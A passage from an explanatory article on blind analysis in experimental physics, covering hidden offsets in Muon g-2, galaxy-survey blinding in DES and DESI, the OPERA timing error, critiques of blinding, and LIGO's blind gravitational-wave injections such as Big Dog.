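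Klein and Roodman explain why SNO both added and removed events. If a team only adds events, the analysts know that the true number cannot exceed the number they see. If that number already looks too low, they might search harder for reasons why the detector missed events than for reasons why it counted too many. Removing events as well hides this upper limit. If 20% to 40% of events are removed, the original total could be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.67 times what remained, a much wider range than the final uncertainty of roughly 8%.

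Shortly before publication the team restored the real data and repeated the fits. The first measurement had been 5.09 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 million. The blind measurement was 4.90 million, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 million. This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two open analyses, because the team could not have adjusted the blind analysis to match the first result.

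### Moving the galaxies

Blinding is harder in cosmology, because cosmologists usually want to measure several quantities at once and need to check different kinds of measurement against each other. The Dark Energy Survey (DES), which mapped galaxies using a telescope in Chile, measured how galaxies cluster and how the gravity of matter in front of them distorts their shapes. Both depend on how clumpy the matter in the universe is. Adding a separate random offset to each measurement would have made it impossible to see whether the two agreed.

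Muir and colleagues proposed a solution in 2020. They collect all the measured statistics in a long list, the data vector $d$, and use theory to calculate what that list should look like in a universe with a given set of properties $\theta$. Then they shift the whole list:

$$d_{\text{blind}} = d + m(\theta_{\text{ref}} + \Delta\theta) - m(\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $m$ is the theoretical prediction, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is a publicly known reference universe and $\Delta\theta$ is a secret change to it. The shifted list looks like real data from a slightly different universe. If clustering suggests a clumpiness of 0.80 and lensing suggests 0.76, the shift might turn these into about 0.85 and 0.81. The team can see that the two disagree and investigate, but it cannot tell which is closer to other telescopes' results. The method is approximate because the team calculates the shift for the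 reference universe, which may differ from the real one. In simulations of DES data, Muir and colleagues found that the method barely affected the consistency checks.

Other schemes work one step earlier, by altering the catalogue of galaxies. In the analysis of its first year of data, DES scaled the measured ellipticity of every galaxy by the same secret factor, within about 10% of 1. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, changed the redshifts in its catalogue for its 2024 results. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, and cosmologists use it to work out distance. DESI moved its galaxies to where they would appear if the universe had expanded in a secretly different way, so every later step of the analysis used the altered positions. The results included hints that dark energy may be changing over time,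 which many cosmologists strongly hope is true or strongly hope is false.

### Matching the method to the measurement

| What the team hides | What it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The region where a signal would appear | Searches for rare events with a known signature | E791 |
| The final number | Precision measurements of one quantity | KTeV |
| The true number of events | Rates and flows that depend on a count | SNO |
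| The true positions, shapes or statistics of galaxies | Many linked measurements at once | DES, DESI |
| Most of the data | Searches where the signal could be anywhere | LIGO's early burst search |

Klein and Roodman write that a box is the wrong method if physicists need the signal events themselves to check how well the experiment works. Searches for new particles of unknown mass have a long history of false signals, but they are difficult to blind because there is no one place to put the box. Of the methods in the review, only dividing the data is easy to apply to these searches. They also point out that no blind method works if physicists accept or reject events by looking at each one.

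### A clock set slightly wrong

Fermilab's Muon g−2 experiment used most of these ideas together. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a spinning magnet. The magnet's strength depends on a number called g, which is slightly more than 2. Half the excess over 2, $a = (g-2)/2$, is affected by every kind of particle in nature, including any that nobody has discovered. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had measured $a$ to about half a part per million, and the result differed from the theoretical prediction by around 3.5 sigma, or about two parts per million. Physicists hoped that unknown particles explained the gap.

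The Fermilab team therefore started with two well-known numbers that its result could drift towards, and a possible discovery depended on the difference between them. Brookhaven had already guarded against such drift by having one group measure the muons' frequency and another the magnetic field, each with its own secret offset, so that neither could calculate $a$ alone.

Fermilab stored muons in a magnetic ring about 14 metres across. As a muon circles, its spin direction turns slightly faster than its direction of travel, and the difference between the two rates is proportional to $a$. Muons decay into positrons, and the most energetic positrons tend to fly off in the direction of the spin, so the rate of energetic positrons recorded by detectors inside the ring rose and fell about 229,000 times a second. The physicists calculated $a$ by dividing that frequency by a measure of the magnetic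 field and multiplying by known constants.

*Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team measured frequency with a clock whose exact rate they did not know. The clock should have ticked at 40 MHz but ran at a secret rate between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. A slow clock makes every frequency look too high. At 39.998 MHz, a true frequency of 229,077.5 cycles per second would appear as about 229,089. Across the range of possible clock settings, the measured frequency would vary by more than 11 cycles per second, while the disagreement between Brookhaven and theory was about half a cycle per second.

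Physicists also hid the clock rate in an earlier experiment, *MuLan*, which measured the muon's lifetime. They knew the rate only as 451.0 ± 0.2 MHz until they had finished, according to *Detailed Report of the MuLan Measurement of the Positive Muon Lifetime* (2012). A hardware offset must be large enough to hide the answer but small enough not to disturb the apparatus. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) explains this choice for a Japanese experiment that adds a secret offset to a microwave frequency. The offset is at most 8 kHz in either direction, a range in which the microwaves' intensity hardly changes. A program encrypts the number, and the team leaves it with someone outside the collaboration.

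The Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment kept its clock frequency secret from the collaboration. Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* dates the first setting to March 2018, when two of the laboratory's scientists from outside the collaboration chose the frequency. Greg Bock, Joe Lykken and Rick Ford set and watched over the clock during the experiment's life, and Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) thank them in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*. According to *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020), the clock was covered and locked to keep the collaboration out, and independent Fermilab scientists checked it every week. The team compared it with a second clock, also secretly set, to detect any drift without revealing either frequency.

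The locked clock hid the answer from everyone equally, so it could not stop one group of analysts from drifting towards another group's result. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains how the team used software to prevent this. Each group chose a phrase, and a program turned the phrase into a random offset, mostly within 24 parts per million either way, which it added to that group's result without displaying it. The same phrase always produced the same offset, so a determined cheat could probably have worked it out, and the method therefore depended on the analysts' honesty in a way that the locked clock did not.

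For the last and largest set of data, from 2020 to 2023, five teams worked separately with four methods of reconstructing the positrons' signals. Two more teams, also under software blinding, analysed the magnetic field. The groups switched to a shared offset, still secret, to compare results only after each of the five had finished its analysis and estimated its systematic errors, and independent reviewers had examined the work. The comparison exposed small problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the final average. Correcting them, before anyone knew the answer, changed those results by a few parts per billion, against a final uncertainty of 127.

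The larger data set also revealed three faults in the team's earlier published results, including a sign error. Correcting them moved the first result by 50 parts per billion and the second by 98, about half of the second result's stated uncertainty. All three corrections happened to point in the same direction. A reader might well suspect such a coincidence if the physicists had made the corrections after seeing the new answer, but they finalised them first. (The sign error had survived an earlier blind analysis, since blinding does not remove mistakes in the method.)

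According to Khechadoorian's *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2*, the collaboration, which had 176 members by the end, had to finalise its results and agree unanimously before revealing the clock.

The Muon g-2 team opened the first envelope at a teleconference on 25 February 2021, described in Magnetics Magazine's *Game Changer*. Slides by Hertzog, a member of the team, show two envelopes, one marked UW and one Fermilab, with the same number inside. The result matched Brookhaven's, and the gap between the combined result and theory rose to 4.2 sigma. The second unblinding took place in Liverpool on 24 July 2023, after a unanimous vote. The new result agreed with the first, though a disagreement would have been embarrassing. James Mott, one of the physicists, told the American Physical Society that blinding is "the right scientific thing to do, but it is so nerve wracking". Lusiani (2025),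 another member, dates the last unblinding meeting to 20 May 2025.

The final Fermilab value, published that June, is 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 0.000000000148, or 127 parts per billion. This is better than the experiment's design goal and over four times more precise than Brookhaven's measurement. The new data agreed with the earlier runs.

By then the discrepancy had mostly disappeared, because an international group of theorists had revised its recommended prediction in 2025 to a value that agrees with the measurement. Aguillard and colleagues attribute the change almost entirely to one part of the prediction, which the theorists had previously worked out from measurements of electron–positron collisions and now took from large computer calculations. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) reports that the puzzle is now why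 the older method gives a different answer.

The hidden clock protected only the experimental result from bias. Theorists who calculate the predicted value by combining old collision data also make defensible choices about which data to use and how to weight them, and they could see the experimental value while they did so. In *Muon g-2*, Keshavarzi, Nomura and colleagues (2024) describe a way to blind that calculation too.

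### Rules for opening the box

How well a secret offset protects against bias depends on what the physicists must do before they see the true result and what they may do afterwards. It does little good if they can see the result, dislike it and redo the analysis.

BABAR's physicists had doubts about blind analysis when they adopted it, but it became routine, and the collaboration built it into its internal reviews. Analysts presented their work with the result still hidden and revised it in response to colleagues' criticism. They could unblind only when a wider group or a review committee was satisfied. Klein and Roodman recommend that analysts not make this decision themselves. Reviewers also benefit, because they have to judge the method without knowing whether they like the result.

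Before it removed the last blinds, the Muon g−2 team also decided to publish its result, whatever it was. Otherwise the team could have held back an unwelcome number, bringing back the bias that the blinding had kept out. After revealing the mass of its small weight, the Irvine gravity group found ways to improve its analysis, but it still published the original result and reported the improved analysis later.

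Teams sometimes find mistakes after unblinding, and Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result that the team knows is wrong. Suppose a team unblinds a search and finds three events that were obviously caused by a detector fault and that the cuts should have removed. The team can keep the events, treat them as background and accept a weaker limit, or it can add the missing cut and work out how much the late change affects the statistics. Klein and Roodman accept either option, though they prefer that the team choose in advance. They do not accept adjusting a cut to remove or keep a particular event. Their general rule is that the publication should describe the whole procedure, including any cuts added after unblinding.

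According to NIST, the US standards institute, its physicist Stephan Schlamminger spent ten years repeating a 2007 French experiment to measure the gravitational constant. He worried that he would unconsciously steer towards the French value, so a colleague, Patrick Abbott, subtracted a secret number from the weights of some of the metal masses and sealed the number in an envelope. In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realised that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure, so he waited. He might not have been looking for that effect if he had already seen an answer that pleased him.

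He opened the envelope during a conference talk on 11 July 2024. The number had to be fairly large and negative to give the result he expected, and it was, but over the rest of the day he realised that it was too large. He and his collaborators spent almost two more years on the analysis before they published in April 2026. The analysis was no longer blind during that time, which is when a team that disliked its number would have been most tempted to adjust it. The value they published is 0.0235% below the French one.

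## What blind analysis costs and what it misses

Blind analysis does not reveal faults in the equipment, so a team can follow its rules carefully and still announce a badly wrong result. This happened in 2011 to the team running OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that recorded neutrinos sent through the Earth from CERN, 730 kilometres away. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) before light would have.

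### A blind result that was wrong

Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, explain that they blinded the analysis by deliberately using timing and distance values from 2006, before they had calibrated much of the equipment. With those values the neutrinos appeared 1,048.5 nanoseconds early, a figure too absurd to give any hint of the real answer. The team then calibrated the whole timing chain, opened the box and applied all the corrections together. They came to −987.8 nanoseconds and left 60.7, six sigma away from the speed of light. (This was weaker blinding than Fermilab's locked clock. The hidden offset was the sum of the team's own calibrations, so anyone who had collected them all could have worked out the answer.)

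One of the calibrations was wrong. A GPS receiver on the surface sent time signals to the detector's master clock through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. The team put the delay in the fibre at 40,996 nanoseconds, give or take 1, but it was about 73 nanoseconds longer because the fibre was not properly connected to the clock. The clock therefore ran late, which made the neutrinos look early. It also ticked too fast, by about one part in eight million, which partly offset the first error. With both errors corrected, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early with an uncertainty of about 11, which is consistent with travelling at the speed of light.

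Adam and colleagues dated the fault using cosmic-ray muons that passed through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the fibre was reconnected. All the neutrino data in the original analysis came from the years in between.

More data from the same apparatus did not expose the error. In autumn 2011 CERN sent protons in pulses about 3 nanoseconds long, so the team could time each neutrino individually. The neutrinos again appeared to arrive early, because the test used the same faulty clock. Physicists settled the matter with another special run in May 2012. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) reports that OPERA and other experiments at Gran Sasso all found neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

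Blinding may even have delayed the discovery of the fault. Neutrinos from a supernova in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, and OPERA's deviation was about 12,000 times larger. The supernova neutrinos had much less energy, so the two results did not strictly contradict each other, but a physicist who saw the 60-nanosecond discrepancy early on would have suspected the clocks at once. An implausible value is evidence of a mistake, so *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011) goes too far when it defends blinding on the ground that the value of a measurement "does not contain any information about its correctness".

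Relying on such evidence exposes only errors that move the answer away from what people expect. If the neutrinos had really been 73 nanoseconds late, the bad connection would have made them look exactly as fast as light, and nobody would have had a reason to check the fibre. Blinding makes a team look for errors before it knows whether they move the answer toward or away from what it expects. The team can still doubt the answer after unblinding, as OPERA's physicists did.

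### Faults inside the box

Hiding part of the data can also conceal a fault that would be obvious to anyone looking at it. CDMSlite, a germanium detector in the Soudan mine in Minnesota, searched for light dark-matter particles, which would leave only tiny amounts of energy when they hit a nucleus. *Low-Mass Dark Matter Search with CDMSlite* (2017) describes a cluster of events that appeared between 100 and 200 electronvolts in the second part of the 2014 run, in the energy range where a light particle might show up. The events were absent from the first part of the run and mostly came from under a single sensor, so the team concluded that the instrument was producing them, though it never found out how.

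Loer (2019), in *Blinding Strategies for Dark Matter Searches*, says the cluster would not have been visible in a box analysis. The team would have finished its cuts, opened the box and found an excess just where it hoped to see dark matter. Instead, it chose how much of the detector's outer region to exclude partly to remove the cluster. Some of the cluster probably leaked through anyway, since the rate at the lowest energies was still about ten times higher in the second part of the run than in the first.

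The analysts in this example chose a cut to remove events they could see in the signal region, which is exactly what blinding is supposed to prevent. They could have removed real dark matter events in the same way if they had not believed in them. But they had good grounds for the cut, because there is no reason to expect dark matter events to favor one sensor or to start halfway through a run.

A box works badly if physicists do not understand their backgrounds before they start. Loer points out that most searches for the lightest dark matter have no good way to tell a signal from a background, so physicists can learn little about what is inside the box from the events outside it. A related experiment, SuperCDMS, found an excess of apparently good events in a detector with a short-circuited electrode. Later inspection showed that the background model had probably treated that electrode incorrectly.

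Physicists have found ways to lessen this drawback. *DarkSide-50 532-day Dark Matter Search with Low-Radioactivity Argon* (2018) describes an analysis in which researchers hid a region larger than any they expected to search. They opened parts of it in stages, first to study particular backgrounds and later to test their predictions, and kept the search region itself closed until the end.

For its next run, the CDMSlite team left every event visible but replaced a secret number of them, between 280 and 840, with fakes that resembled dark matter. This method, called salting, let analysts study any event without knowing how many were real. According to *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), the team wanted to see every event because the instrument's noise changed over time. In the signal region, 401 real events passed the cuts, along with fakes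 equal to 26% of that number.

Salting requires a team to know what a signal looks like well enough to fool its own members. Loer says the detectors for the successor experiment are too new for that, so the team plans to develop its first analysis on a quarter of the data and then discard it. A search with no background would lose 25% of its sensitivity this way, and one limited by random background would lose about 13%.

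### Preconceptions after unblinding

Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that blinding can "severely inhibit the search for systematic errors" and that preconceptions return once the physicists see their result. He draws largely on the examples Klein and Roodman chose to illustrate the method.

Suppose a team opens a box in which it expects almost no background and finds three events that look quite unlike the signal. Its 90% upper limit is 6.7 expected events if it counts them as possible signal and 2.3 if it dismisses them. Klein and Roodman allow the team to interpret such events as background, though they warn that judging individual events after the fact is "fraught with difficulty". Golub's objection is strong here because the team's decision depends on its ideas about what a signal should look like, and it now knows which decision gives the better result.

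*Improved WIMP-search reach of the CDMS II germanium data* (2015) describes a search in which physicists hid the signal region while they set their cuts, then found candidate events in several analyses of the same data. The paper attributes the large number in one analysis to background events with unusually little ionization that leaked past the cuts, and it gives new estimates of the leakage made after unblinding. This explanation may well be right, but blinding did not protect it from bias, because the physicists had already seen the results.

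One good answer, from Klein and Roodman, is to use a statistical fit that assigns each event a probability of being signal or background. If the team fixes the fit in advance, an event that looks wrong automatically counts for little, and nobody has to decide whether to keep it after seeing it. The fit can still be wrong about an unforeseen background, so the team may face a milder version of the same choice.

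Golub also discusses the Irvine gravity experiment, whose physicists published their first blind result and later an improved one. Publishing a blind result, even when the team already knows how to improve it, lets readers compare the two and see how far the late changes moved the answer. In an open analysis, readers could not have told those changes apart from dozens of others. Preconceptions return after unblinding, as Golub says, but by then the team has a result on record, and readers can judge each change.

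The objection that blinding gets in the way is harder to answer in the case of KTeV. The secret sign hindered the analysis there, so the physicists had to remove it early and accept weaker blinding.

Golub's remaining example comes from the physicist Burton Richter, whose story Klein and Roodman tell as a warning. Richter was searching for a rare decay of the pion into a positron and a neutrino. He concentrated on reducing backgrounds because an earlier experiment had ruled out a rate above about one in a million. Then he heard that CERN physicists had seen the decay at a rate of about one in ten thousand. He changed the timing of his search and found the signal, which he said "could have been seen on the first day".

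Klein and Roodman take this danger seriously, but reply that a team that explores a small part of its data without blinding would not miss so large a signal. The story is also a strange argument against blinding, since Richter missed the decay partly because he believed an earlier result.

Separate teams can each steer their analyses towards the same expected result. For example, two groups that both expect to find nothing can each keep inventing cuts until nothing is left. Loer therefore calls it a fallacy to rely on independent analyses as a less intrusive protection, as critics sometimes propose.

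### Does blinding change the results?

Golub considers the evidence of bias in physics thin, and Klein and Roodman themselves say they cannot be sure bias has affected any measurements. They recount that four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 were about 17 kilometres per second too low, although the physicists used different techniques. In 1957 the physicist R. T. Birge suggested that stopping bias was one reason. Jeng found a similar pattern in measurements of a quantity that describes CP violation in kaons. The measurements clustered around one value for years and then jumped to another, many error bars away.

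More recent measurements also look suspicious. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* says that results from LEP and a rival collider at Stanford agree "far too well" with each other and with the Standard Model. Bailey found that two physics measurements of the same quantity are more likely to agree if they were published at about the same time, which is not true in medicine. He attributes this to either shared expectations, which would be a reason to blind, or shared methods, which would not, but he cannot tell which from his data.

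These patterns suggest there may be a problem, but they are not evidence that blinding fixes it. If it does, results should have become more scattered relative to their stated errors as physicists adopted blinding in the 1990s and 2000s. Bailey measured this scatter with a number that would be about 1 if the errors were accurate and smaller if results agreed too well. For particle physics it is 1.05 over all years and 1.0 for measurements since 2000. For the properties of the more stable particles it is 0.86 over all years and 0.90 since 2000, a change no larger than the uncertainty.

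Bailey also compared BABAR and Belle, a similar experiment in Japan, with other recent experiments. BABAR blinded its analyses, and the two experiments together score 0.91, against 0.79 for the others. One would expect a higher score if blinding stopped results from drifting together, but Bailey sees no significant difference between the groups overall, and he did not check which of the other experiments were blind. Neither he nor Klein and Roodman compared blind measurements with open ones, which is the comparison needed to judge the effect of blinding.

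Single cases are too imprecise to show how much bias blinding removes. SNO, the solar neutrino experiment, checked its first measurement only by holding back 30% of the data, but fully blinded its second. The two measurements differed by 0.19 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, but the uncertainty on that difference is about 0.7 million, so a moderate bias in the first would not have shown up.

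The effect is probably small enough to need a large study. If open analyses drifted towards the accepted value by 0.3 of their stated error on average, and blind ones did not drift, researchers would need about 175 measurements of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at p < 0.05, even if every stated error were accurate. Bailey's collection contains 3,041 measurements of stable-particle properties, so there may be enough material if somebody reads the papers and records which analyses were blind. The comparison would still be imperfect, because physicists do not choose at random which analyses to blind.

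For now, the main argument for blinding is that the bias is easy to produce in simulations and usually takes little work to prevent. Klein and Roodman say that in their examples blinding slowed the work only because analysts checked more carefully before unblinding. They think blinding is worth the effort mainly because modern experiments are so expensive that a biased result may stand for years before anyone can repeat the experiment.

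## Blind injections in the search for gravitational waves

Blinding stops physicists from steering an analysis towards a signal, but a blinded team may still miss a real signal, or find one and fail to agree that it is real. This worried physicists searching for gravitational waves, the slight stretching and squeezing of space that Einstein's theory predicts when, for example, two black holes spiral into each other. Joseph Weber, who pioneered the search, thought he had detected them, but by 1975 hardly anyone believed him. As the sociologist Harry Collins recounts in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), about half a dozen later claims failed too. The teams therefore practised making a discovery by planting fake signals in their own data.

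### How to fake a gravitational wave

LIGO has two observatories about 3,000 kilometres apart, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Each compares the lengths of two four-kilometre arms by bouncing laser light off mirrors at their ends. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm while it shortens the other, and the instruments can detect a difference of about a ten-thousandth of the diameter of a proton. LIGO's physicists analyse their data together with data from Virgo, a similar detector near Pisa in Italy.

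Physicists simulate a gravitational wave by pushing a mirror in the detector, which is called a hardware injection. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, explain that moving the mirror at the end of one arm is enough. If this lengthens the arm, a control system shortens the other to hold their average length steady. LIGO's early detectors used magnets attached to the mirrors. Since December 2015, physicists have instead pushed the mirror with a laser beam, varying its pressure to match the shape of the wave. The instrument responds almost exactly as it would to a real wave, so the injection tests everything from the mirror to the final statistics. Physicists can also use it to check whether one detector's readings have the wrong sign relative to the other's. In a software injection, analysts add a fake signal to the recorded data. This does not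 test the instrument, but it is so easy that they make thousands.

Physicists normally mark the time of a hardware injection in the data, and analysts leave that time out of their results. In a blind injection, the physicists leave the time unmarked. During the 2010 exercise, about five people knew the secret, and many of LIGO's top managers did not. LIGO physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein describe in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* how the injections left traces in certain data channels, which everyone else had promised not to open.

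The injectors seal a record of what they did in an envelope, which stays closed until the searches are complete. Everyone knows that they may have injected nothing. If the analysts knew that there was exactly one fake signal, they could assume that the first convincing signal was the fake and relax. If they knew that there was none, the exercise would serve no purpose. Because they don't know whether anything was injected, any candidate might be real or fake. They therefore have as much reason for caution when nothing was injected as when something was, although an exercise without an injection does not test whether they can find a signal.

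### Measuring the noise with shifted data

The detectors record short bursts of noise, or glitches, more often than a bell curve would predict, so the physicists have to measure how often noise looks like a wave. They can do this because the detectors are in different places. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and reaches the second LIGO site within a hundredth of a second of the first, so a real event has to appear at both sites within that time. Glitches at the two sites sometimes coincide by accident. To find out how often, the analysts shift one site's data by a few seconds and search again. The shift is much longer than a wave's travel time between the sites, so the coincidences in the shifted data are accidents.

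Each new shift provides another stretch of observing time. Six months of data and 100 shifts give about 50 years. The false-alarm rate of a candidate is then

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{shifted events at least as strong as the candidate}}{\text{total shifted observing time}}$$

If 50 years of shifted data contain two such events, noise alone would produce one about every 25 years. If they contain none, the analysts can say only that the rate is probably below about one in 50 years, and they need more shifts to estimate it more precisely.

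The method assumes that noise at the two sites is unrelated. A disturbance that reached both sites at once would coincide in the real data but not in the shifted data, so the calculated rate would be far too low. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, says that lightning storms, resonances in the Earth's magnetic field and the GPS timing system shared by both sites could cause these disturbances. He reports no evidence of short bursts of noise that affect both sites together. The observatories have hundreds of microphones, seismometers, magnetometers and other sensors to detect such disturbances.

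Shifted data also let the analysts work blind. They choose their cuts using shifted data and simulated signals before looking at the unshifted data, where a real wave would appear. In the 2007 search for bursts, they set the cuts so that noise would produce about 0.05 events or fewer in each search. Like the E787 team, they tuned the cuts on one part of the background and measured the false-alarm rate on the rest.

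Opening the box can still be awkward. In early 2003 the team ran a strictly blind search for short bursts, with a 5% chance that noise would cross the threshold. One event crossed it in all three detectors that LIGO had at the time. A propeller plane had flown low over Hanford, and its sound reached both detectors there at the same moment as a small upward fluctuation at Livingston. Microphones at Hanford had clearly recorded the plane. The team had no rule for discarding data affected by planes because private planes are not allowed to fly over Hanford, but this pilot was lost. Weinstein recalls a long "religious war" over whether to discard the event, between statistical purists and colleagues who thought it was too early for strict blinding.

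### The Equinox Event

On 21 September 2007 the LIGO detectors recorded a brief burst, which physicists named the Equinox Event after the date. The burst came during a blind injection exercise that covered four months of data. According to Physics World's *the ghost in the machine*, only one or two members of the collaboration would have known if it was a fake.

Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010), in *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run*, describe a search for bursts of any shape with three different programs. After they had fixed their cuts, a single event from one program survived. They found no fault in the instruments, and no sensor had recorded a disturbance. But the event was at about 110 Hz, where the noise was unstable, and a second program ranked it among ordinary noise. The third program did not cover that frequency.

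The analysts then produced about 500 years of shifted data and found that noise would produce such an event about once in 43 years. But they had run many searches, with different programs, combinations of detectors and frequency bands, which added up to 5.1 years of searching. The chance that noise would produce at least one event this unusual in 5.1 years is $1 - e^{-5.1/43}$, or about 11%. This is another example of the look-elsewhere effect. Abadie and colleagues considered the probability too high to exclude an accident, and they neither confirmed the event nor ruled it out.

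Physicists argued for 18 months over what to say about the Equinox Event before they learned that it was a fake signal. Collins watched the whole argument and writes in *Gravity's Ghost* that some people were badly hurt and some got very angry.

It is unclear whether they had passed the test. They had found the fake signal and reconstructed its shape accurately, and they were right not to announce a discovery when noise had a one-in-ten chance of producing the event. But they would not have announced a real wave of the same strength either. Collins reports that nobody was sure whether the exercise had succeeded, and that the number of contradictory views at the post-mortem surprised even him.

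The injectors had also planted a second fake, which the analysts missed in their main search. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) says it imitated the signal from two objects, 1.1 and 5.1 times the mass of the Sun, spiralling together. Earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at Livingston at the time, and the team's quality rules removed that period from the data. The analysts had planned to search such periods later for very strong signals, but the details of the fakes were revealed after the main search, before they could do so.

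When the analysts did look, the second fake signal was obvious. It was stronger than anything in the shifted data, so its false-alarm rate was below about one in 14 years. They concluded that, if they had not known about the injection, they would probably have pursued the signal and ruled out the earthquakes as its cause. They may be right, but they already knew the answer, and a blind injection is supposed to test such judgements without that knowledge.

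### Big Dog

Kanner's phone woke him at 2:40 in the morning on 16 September 2010. An alert system he had helped to build, which searched data from LIGO and Virgo as they arrived, had found a loud event. The plots showed a chirp, the rising tone expected when two black holes or neutron stars (the collapsed cores of dead stars) spiral together and merge. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it for about half an hour and then alerted robotic telescopes. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the physicists called it Big Dog. Fairhurst's *The Big Dog "GW event"!* gives the uncertainty in its position as more than 160 square degrees, about 800 times the area of the full Moon, and the telescopes could photograph only part of that.

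In the main analysis, researchers compared the data with a library of calculated chirps and ranked events by strength and by how well they matched a chirp. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), Big Dog was 15 times as strong as the typical noise at Hanford and 10 times as strong at Livingston. Virgo was about a quarter as sensitive, and nothing there crossed the threshold.

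The first 100 time shifts showed only that the false-alarm rate was below one in 23 years. The analysts therefore shifted four months of data by every possible multiple of five seconds, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years. Five events were at least as strong as Big Dog, or one every 40,000 years. But the analysts had sorted events into six categories, by mass and by combination of detectors, and a false alarm could have occurred in any of them, which raised the rate to about one in 7,000 years. The chance that noise would produce such an event in the 0.47 years of data was therefore about 7 in 100,000, or 3.8 sigma.

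All five of the shifted events combined Big Dog's own signal at Hanford with an unrelated glitch at Livingston. When the analysts left out the eight seconds around Big Dog, no shifted event was as strong. The Hanford signal belongs in the background if Big Dog was noise but not if it was a gravitational wave, so removing it assumes that Big Dog was a wave. Weinstein calls these pairings "little dogs" and knows of no right way to treat them. He says that removing them is a dangerous form of unblinding and that leaving them in is "crazy", so he recommends calculating the rate both ways. The collaborations published the less favourable figure. Without the little dogs, the 200,000 years of shifted data would have supported a claim of only about 4.2 sigma.

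Other analysts searching for bursts of any shape also found the event, but with much lower significance. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the second joint LIGO-Virgo run* (2012) gives a false-alarm rate of once in 1.1 years after allowing for all the searches. Hayama (2011), in *Blind Injection Studies in LVC*, gives once in 3.27 years, which is consistent with that figure if it covers only one of the three frequency bands searched. The threshold was once in eight years per band, so the burst search alone would not have produced a detection. Its result was weaker because few glitches resemble a chirp, while a search for any shape picks up many more of them.

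Hayama describes two more programs that missed the signal because of a loud glitch at Livingston nine seconds earlier. In one program the glitch spoiled the estimate of the ordinary noise level, and the other picked out the glitch instead of the signal. When the analysts directed the second program to the right moment, the chirp was clearly visible. The timing was unlucky, since such glitches occurred 10 to 30 times a day and at most about one signal in 300 would arrive so soon after one. The analysts also had to check whether the glitch had caused the chirp. The two did not overlap, because the chirp swept through the detector's range in less than four seconds, and the analysts found no connection when they removed the glitch and repeated the analysis.

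The physicists spent six months on these checks and on a discovery paper. Hundreds of them argued over the wording. Some wanted to claim only "evidence", some wanted to wait for more events, and others were confident enough to make a bolder claim. They compromised on a paper whose title claimed "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves" from two merging black holes. A separate committee checked the work.

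About 300 members met in Arcadia, California, on 14 March 2011, and another 100 joined by video. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* reports that they voted unanimously that the work was good enough to announce the first detection. They opened champagne, and then Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, opened the envelope and told them that Big Dog was a fake signal.

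The fake signal contained two mistakes. The paper described a pair of black holes, but the injectors had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star, in a part of the sky far from Canis Major. Their old software used an outdated model of the waveform, which made the pair look like two black holes. The software also had a sign error in the signal for one detector, which changed the apparent position. The physicists worked this out within hours and easily recovered the intended properties once they had allowed for the errors. The analysts had therefore described the signal in the data quite well.

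The 2010 exercise also included a fake signal from a spinning neutron star, which should emit a steady wave at a nearly constant frequency. The fake lasted about 20 days. According to Hayama, the analysts' usual programs could not find such a short-lived signal without a change to the observing interval, although it was about three times as strong as Big Dog at Hanford. The analysts found it only in a follow-up, using a narrower search. Somebody had again revealed the injection before they finished analysing that part of the run.

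The teams therefore spoiled two of these four planted signals as tests by revealing them too soon. There may have been other planted signals. The Gravitational Wave Open Science Center, which publishes LIGO's data, lists six injection times between April and September 2010 in its *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*. The list includes both blind injections and tests of the blind injection system. Big Dog, the last of the six, was the only blind merger signal that the injectors added to the detectors together, as a real wave would appear.

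### What the exercises taught and what they cost

The exercises revealed faults that nobody had noticed. Hayama's lessons from Big Dog include checking that the noise is steady before estimating its level, and writing programs that can handle more than one event in the same stretch of data. O'Shaughnessy, who helped lead the review of the analysts' claims about the source, says in *Big Dig* (2013) that the exercise was the first realistic test of the programs that estimate a signal's properties, and that it led the collaborations to build a single shared code library for this purpose.

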